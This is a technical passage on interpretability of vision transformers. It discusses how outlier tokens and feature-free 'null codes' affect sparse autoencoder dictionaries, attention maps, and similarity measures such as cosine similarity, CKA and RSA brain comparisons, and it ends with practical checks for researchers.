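Ro and colleagues classify dictionary entries by how much of the image they draw on, which they call information scope. They apply the same shifted-crop test to each entry of an autoencoder trained on CLIP's last layer, using the five images that activate the entry most. The score is again the distance between the two crops' maps, now divided by the grid's diagonal. They call low-scoring entries local and high-scoring ones global.

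In CLIP-B/16, outlier tokens mainly activate the global group, with an average activation of 83.5 compared with 10.4 for the local group. On ordinary tokens, the averages are 1.7 and 31.5. To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part from every token and trained new linear probes on the rest. The last three columns give ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP model | Entries in the global group | Original tokens | Without global group | Without local group |
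|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 29% | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14 | 15% | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| L/14, 336-pixel images | 32% | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Accuracy improved slightly without the global group. For segmentation with B/16, removing the local group cut the score from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global group barely changed it (26.0). The local entries evidently hold most of the detail. It is harder to tell what the global group holds, because the tokens without the local group also contain everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That unreconstructed content could partly explain the high accuracies in the last column.

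The score also differs slightly from scope, because it measures whether a concept stays in place rather than whether it depends on distant content. An entry for a constant pattern on outlier tokens would move whenever the outliers move, so it would count as global even if it contained no information about the image. The rabbit's Elsewhere concept would probably count as local, even though it depends on a rabbit many patches away, because it covers nearly the whole background and a shift of one patch should hardly change its map. The masking test measures dependence on distant content more directly.

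### Checking entries against annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries correspond to human-annotated concepts. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 entries on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of photographs, either of birds with 312 annotated attributes (CUB) or of everyday scenes with labelled objects (COCO).

For each attribute, they first pick the entry that is active on the set of images that best matches those annotated with the attribute. They set aside the images it covers and pick another entry for those that remain, up to three entries in all. An image counts as a match if any chosen entry is active on it, and the score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Groups of up to three entries consistently scored higher than single entries.

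A match might still be a coincidence, so they also made pairs of images that differ in one respect. For example, they used an image generator to add spots to a bird's plain breast or remove an umbrella from a street scene. After the bird edit, the entries matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The perturbation score is the average change in the entries that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off.

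As a check, Klotz and colleagues computed the scores for untrained autoencoders with random weights. Their own two scores dropped sharply. Of three existing measures, one barely changed, another changed only on COCO, and the third was better for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence unless an untrained autoencoder gets a much lower one.

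Larger dictionaries were not always better. For one common type trained on the birds, the matches improved up to 2,048 entries, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their advice may not apply to the DINOv2 dictionary, which has nearly eight times as many entries as their largest but describes individual tokens from far more varied images.

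These scores don't depend on where in the image an entry fires. The Elsewhere concept for rabbits could match the annotation "rabbit" perfectly without ever firing on a rabbit. Network Dissection compares locations, so it would never label the concept "rabbit" and might label it "grass". The edited COCO scenes would make a good test for Elsewhere concepts, because each has an object removed while the rest of the scene stays realistic.

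Even an entry that is active in every image can have a respectable matching score. If an attribute is present in a share $p$ of the images, such an entry has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.67 when half the images have the attribute. Its perturbation score would be zero because it never switches on or off.

### Whether a dictionary can reveal a feature-free code

An autoencoder can isolate a feature-free code but cannot identify it as feature-free. If every token contains the same pattern, the autoencoder's constant term can absorb it, in which case the pattern never appears among the entries. If only some tokens contain the pattern, the autoencoder can reconstruct it most efficiently by giving it one or a few entries. The stable kind of autoencoder should do this readily, because a pattern that many tokens share is close to an average of real activations.

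The entry then looks like any other. Someone who inspects its top images will see sky, walls and lawns and label it "plain background". Thasarathan and colleagues trained one dictionary jointly on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT, and list foreground and background among the concepts all three share. A shared background entry could be a background detector or three null codes in the same slot. The reconstruction loss does not distinguish between the two, and under the linear representation hypothesis every recurring direction counts as a feature.

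Activations can help identify a dictionary entry for a null code. The entry should be active in almost every photograph, with nearly the same strength wherever it is active. Holding it at its average strength should not affect the output, even if deleting it does. Naming the entry from its top images does not involve these checks, which need the network as well as the dictionary.

High-norm tokens complicate matters further because the loss uses squared errors. A token ten times longer than the others has a hundred times their squared length. In the largest DINOv2, 2.37 per cent of tokens are about that long, which would give them roughly 70 per cent of the total squared length. An autoencoder therefore has a strong incentive to fit them first. Ro and colleagues did not measure the outliers' share of the loss, but they did report how well their autoencoders reconstruct them:

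| Model | Variance missed, all tokens | Variance missed, outliers | Active entries, all tokens | Active entries, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 9.9% | 2.1% | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 3.9% | 0.1% | 29.4 | 7.3 |
| DINOv2-G | 6.2% | 0.2% | 30.7 | 28.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 21.5% | 10.1% | 32.3 | 10.2 |

Outliers are easier to reconstruct and usually need far fewer entries, as expected of tokens that mostly repeat one pattern. They can also make the overall reconstruction look better than it is. For DINOv2-B, the average cosine similarity between a token and its reconstruction is 0.911, which corresponds to a loss of about 17 per cent in a typical token, but the loss measured by variance is only 3.9 per cent. The 88 per cent for the 32,000-entry dictionary might overstate its quality in the same way, since its data include four registers per image. Rescaling each dimension before training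 would reduce the problem where the outliers' extra length comes from a few extreme dimensions.

A good fit to the outliers also doesn't show that the dictionary has captured what is specific to each image. In CLIP-B/16, the cosine similarity between outliers and their reconstructions is 0.998. The sparsest tokens in ViT-CLIP have a correlation of 0.996. If outliers from different images are that similar, an autoencoder that produced only their shared pattern would also reach about 0.998, the square root of 0.996, even if it lost all the class information that probes find in such tokens. Subtracting the average outlier before training would force the dictionary to account for the differences between images.

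## What these codes do to interpretability methods

A large pattern shared by many tokens can distort the results of methods simpler than sparse autoencoders. Depending on the method, researchers may give a unit the wrong name or get a wrong number for how similar two tokens, layers or networks are. The wrong number is harder to notice because it doesn't look odd.

### Strongly activating images

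A unit that marks uninformative patches can look either polysemantic or like a detector of smooth texture, depending partly on how a researcher displays its top images. Whole photographs might show a dog, a kitchen and a ski slope, while crops around the active patches would show sky, wall and lawn. Robinson and colleagues expected such codes to look polysemantic, writing that they would appear to have "incoherent selectivity" under standard visualisation methods.

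The top images for a dimension often have nothing in common that people can see. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reduced each of 162 models' similarities among 22,248 object photographs to 50 dimensions. They scored every dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, and online raters looked at the top 64 photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. The raters saw no common object or visual property in 78 per cent of the dimensions least shared between models, compared with 4 per cent of the most widely shared.

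The incoherent dimensions contributed about as much to their models' similarity structure as the others did, which is a reason not to discard them as noise. The correlation between how widely models shared a dimension and how much it contributed was 0.01. This does not make the incoherent dimensions null codes, because each dimension describes a whole photograph rather than a patch, and Mahner and colleagues note that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

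Comparing patches within one image works better, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found the register neurons this way. But the comparison requires a map of token norms, which a gallery of top images doesn't provide.

### Attention maps and activation maps

A bright patch in an attention map has a large attention weight, but its contribution to the head's output is that weight times its value vector. If the CLS token gives 40 per cent of its attention to a patch of sky whose value vector has length 0.1, and 2 per cent to a dog's ear whose value vector has length 5, the sky contributes a vector of length 0.04 and the ear one of length 0.1. The ear contributes more, although the sky is twenty times brighter on the map. Researchers have to measure the value vectors in each network, because not every model has short ones at its outliers.

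Adding registers is the tested fix, and it does give cleaner attention maps, but the object doesn't necessarily receive more attention. If the CLS token gives 75 per cent of its attention to a register, the patch map shows only how the other 25 per cent is divided. Rescaling that map to add up to one makes a patch with 2 per cent of the attention look as if it had 8 per cent. Published maps should therefore come with the share of attention that the registers receive.

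Masking out the longest tokens is less reliable, because it misses the bright spots that Baxevanakis and colleagues found on tokens of normal length.

Someone reading an activation map can mistake where a unit fires for what it responds to, as might happen with the Elsewhere concept for rabbits. Fel and colleagues' masking test corrects this mistake. It takes less computation than it might seem to, because one set of masked passes can serve every unit in the network.

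Occlusion tests, which cover part of a picture with a grey square, have a particular weakness with null codes. The square is itself a plain, uninformative region, so it may create the code that the researcher wants to explain. Filling the gap with a piece of another photograph would probably be safer.

### How a shared code distorts similarity

The usual measure of how alike two tokens are is cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In an invented example, two tokens share a code of length 50, and each also has content of length 10 at right angles to the code. If $q$ is the cosine similarity of the contents alone, the similarity of the whole tokens is

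$$\frac{50^2+10^2\,q}{50^2+10^2}=\frac{2500+100\,q}{2600}.$$

For unrelated contents, $q$ is 0 and the score is 0.96. Without the code, the score would be 0. Exactly opposite contents ($q=-1$) would still score 0.92, so the contents can only vary the score between 0.92 and 1.

A token that has the code has a similarity of only 0.20 to a token with the same content but no code. Matching patches therefore look nearly unrelated under this measure, which also makes unrelated patches look nearly identical.

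Euclidean distance works somewhat better. When two tokens both have the code, it cancels, so tokens with unrelated contents are about 14 apart, the same as two ordinary tokens. But a token with the code is about 52 away from every unrelated token without it. In a t-SNE plot, which arranges vectors on a page so that close neighbours stay together, the tokens with the code would probably form a separate cluster whatever their patches showed.

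The code also distorts principal component analysis. If a share $p$ of the tokens has the code, its variance is $2500\,p(1-p)$, which is about 119 when $p$ is 5 per cent. The contents, if they average to zero, have a total variance of 100 across all directions, so the code accounts for about 54 per cent of the combined variance. It must also be the first principal component, because no single direction of content can have a variance above 100. If every token had the code, its variance would be zero and the analysis would miss it.

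The obvious corrections don't all work. The next table shows how similar the two tokens with unrelated contents are after each correction, for 768-dimensional vectors whose content is spread evenly across dimensions.

| Correction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Subtract the average of all tokens | 0.96 |
| Standardise each dimension, code in one dimension | 0.02 |
| Standardise each dimension, code spread over eight | 0.17 |
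| Remove the first principal component | 0 |

Subtracting the average fails because only one token in twenty has the code, so the average contains very little of it. Standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, works well here but less well for a rarer code. If 1 per cent of tokens had the code, spread over eight dimensions, the similarity would still be about 0.5.

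### Rogue dimensions in language models

Researchers first met this problem in language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four transformers with 768 dimensions each. It split the cosine similarity of tokens $u$ and $v$ into one term per dimension, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$. In two late layers of XLNet, one dimension contributed at least 99 per cent of the average similarity between random tokens. The paper calls such dimensions rogue dimensions.

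A large constant would raise all the scores but might not change their order. To rule this out, they recomputed the similarities without the dimension and compared them with the originals. In XLNet's last layer, the new scores explained less than 3 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so a researcher using cosine similarity there would in effect be studying one dimension out of 768.

The networks' predictions depended on these dimensions much less. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted words. But Timkey and van Schijndel did this only in the last four layers, where little computation remains. That may be why the effect was much milder than in CLIP, where deleting massive activations halfway through the network lowered accuracy by many points. The rogue dimensions also carried information, as they responded strongly to full stops and to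 the first position in the text.

To test repairs, they checked whether the corrected similarities agreed better with human ratings of how alike words are:

- Standardising each dimension worked best, with improvements everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
- Subtracting the average helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot between tokens. The invented example fails for the same reason.
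- Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, removing just one was better. For GPT-2, no number helped significantly.
- Comparing the ranks of the entries instead of their values helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

The human ratings matter as much as the corrections, because without an outside standard researchers can see that a correction changes the scores but not whether it improves them. Suitable data exist for vision. For instance, Mahner and colleagues tested their models on people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs.

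### Comparing layers and networks

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for comparing whole layers, is even more sensitive to a dominant direction. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the principal components of two layers, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ list the normalised values of those components for each data point, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

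CKA multiplies variances, so large ones count disproportionately. In the invented example, the code accounts for 54 per cent of the variance. If the content varies equally along 100 directions, two layers that place the code on the same 5 per cent of tokens, but otherwise have nothing in common, get a CKA of 0.99, nearly all of it from the code.

This has happened in real vision networks. CKA made long runs of layers look almost the same in the large ResNets whose activations depended on blue or white backgrounds. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that removing the first principal component nearly eliminated the effect. When Nguyen and colleagues later left out the 10 per cent of images that dominated this component, the effect disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. They also penalised the component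 during training without making the network generalise worse.

In those ResNets, the dominant direction made the layers of one network look alike but separately trained networks look different, because the colour associated with it differed between networks. Null codes could instead make separate networks look more alike than their other content is, if the codes appear on much the same backgrounds in each network and CKA is computed over tokens.

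Some researchers instead check whether each data point has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. One outlier should then affect only a few neighbourhoods, but *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) points out that standard implementations often measure closeness by dot product, which grows with vector length. A vector of length 100 with a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to an ordinary vector of length 10 has a dot product of 150 with it. An exact copy of the ordinary vector has a dot product of 100, so the long vector counts as the closer neighbour. A single outlier can therefore enter almost every neighbourhood. With Euclidean distance, the scores stayed near 1 under severe disturbance, although some kinds of outlier still caused problems.

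*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which compares image networks with text networks, clamps features at their 0.95 quantile before searching for neighbours. This can shrink a code but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing networks with brains

Neuroscientists often ask how closely a vision network's activations resemble activity in the visual cortex, which they usually measure with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a method that tracks changes in blood oxygen. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they compute how much the responses to each pair of images differ, first in the network and then in the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. The main alternative is to use regression to predict brain activity from the network's units. Regression can give a dominant dimension a small weight, but standard RSA doesn't weight dimensions, so each one's influence depends on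 its size.

A null code's effect on RSA depends on how researchers combine an image's 196 tokens into one vector. One option is to concatenate the tokens. With the invented lengths and ten code tokens per image, two unrelated images then have a similarity of 0.56 if their code tokens are in the same ten positions and 0 if they are in different positions. RSA would therefore partly measure whether two photographs have their backgrounds in the same places.

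Robinson and colleagues warn that comparisons with brains "will be influenced" by null codes, but they did not measure the influence. Nobody seems to have removed the null code from a vision network's activations and recomputed the network's similarity to a brain.

The closest evidence is about dominant dimensions in general. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined more than 200,000 principal components from networks with different random seeds, architectures and tasks. Bonner also co-wrote the null-code paper. They call a component universal if other networks' activations predict it well. They compared the networks with fMRI data from eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs. When they kept only the ten, or even five, most universal dimensions of each trained network, its RSA score improved slightly on average.

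Because so few dimensions account for the score, a null code among them could affect it a great deal, but the study doesn't show whether there was one. Some of the top ten components were no more universal than others ranked far below them, so large variance does not make a component universal. The journal version, *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025), reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 between universality and similarity to the brain in trained networks. These fell to 0.29 to 0.40 after the researchers controlled for the components' variance rank, so variance explains only part of the relationship.

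The method would also hide most null codes. To study features rather than locations, Chen and Bonner kept only each channel's highest value in each image. If nearly every image has a code token somewhere, that maximum is about the same across images, and the principal component analysis subtracts it as part of the average. If the code's large entries are negative, taking the maximum discards them.

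Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, looked at single units instead. They predicted one person's fMRI data from a network's units, ranked the units by the size of their regression coefficients, and refitted the model with only the top few per cent. They repeated this after rotating the activations, either at random or onto the principal components. Rotation doesn't change the usual RSA or regression scores, but it can change how many units a good prediction needs. In some transformers, a small set of original units did as well as the same number of principal components, and better than randomly rotated units. For the same transformer design, the effect was stronger after CLIP or self-supervised training than after training on ImageNet labels.

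Robinson and Bonner cite dimensions with large activations as another sign that a network's own axes are special, but they do not report whether the best predictors include these dimensions. A null code could produce some of the original axes' advantage over randomly rotated ones without any unit being brain-like. The code occupies only a few units in the original network, but a random rotation spreads it over all of them. Removing the code before the rotation would show how much of the advantage remains.

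More recent work gives a reason not to read much into a single score. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 models with fMRI from ten people who watched short videos. For most brain regions, several very different models were effectively tied with the best one. The researchers then checked whether a model that matched one region also had that region's typical pattern of similarity to all the others. Every model did worse on this test than one person's brain does when compared with another's.

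The best models equalled or exceeded the agreement between individual brains when measured by regression, but not when measured by RSA. Null codes could contribute to this gap, since only regression can reduce the weight of a dominant dimension, but regression is a more flexible measure with or without null codes. Höfling and colleagues did not examine null codes. They suggest that intermediate scores may largely reflect general visual representations that both brains and models adapt to the statistics of natural scenes.

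The missing test would compute RSA three times: with all activations, without the code, and with only the code's strength at each location. If the score rose without the code, the code had been masking a real resemblance. A drop would be harder to interpret, because many parts of the visual cortex respond to particular places in the visual field, so a map of the plain regions in a photograph might predict their activity without the match being spurious.

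### Why one might go on looking for features

A researcher who looks for features could reply that this evidence concerns one pattern in a few dimensions, and that most other directions may still be features. The shared dimensions do look like features. Chen and Bonner plotted photographs by the 100 most universal dimensions of a late layer, and the photographs formed groups such as animals, food, sports and people. Distances in this plot correlated at 0.35 with distances between the photographs' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, raters saw a common object or idea in 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions.

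In practice, researchers who know about a nuisance code can also subtract it or move it to a register, then keep using the same methods.

This is a good defence of the shared dimensions, but Chen and Bonner found that most components were specific to one network. These components may be features nobody has recognised yet or by-products of training, and the evidence so far doesn't favour either explanation.

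Subtracting the code is safe on a recorded copy of the activations, but not always in the running network. Whether the code is a nuisance also depends on the research question. Someone studying how a network separates objects from their surroundings would be removing part of what they want to understand.

### Checks for a careful study

Most of the checks that would catch these errors are cheap, because they need only the activations that a study has already recorded:

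- Plot the norm and kurtosis of every token, layer by layer, and correlate the most extreme tokens from different images. A correlation near 1 means that the network has a shared code.
- State how the tokens became one vector per image, and give similarity scores with and without the first principal component. Removing the second component instead makes a useful control, because taking away any large component changes the score somewhat.
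- Repeat the comparison with standardised dimensions or ranks, and prefer the version that agrees better with an outside standard such as human judgements.
- Next to an attention map, give the lengths of the value vectors and the share of attention that goes to registers.
- Before naming a unit or dictionary entry, compare the map of where it fires with a map of what it depends on.
- If deleting a code lowers accuracy, replace it with its average, or exchange it between images, before concluding that it held information.
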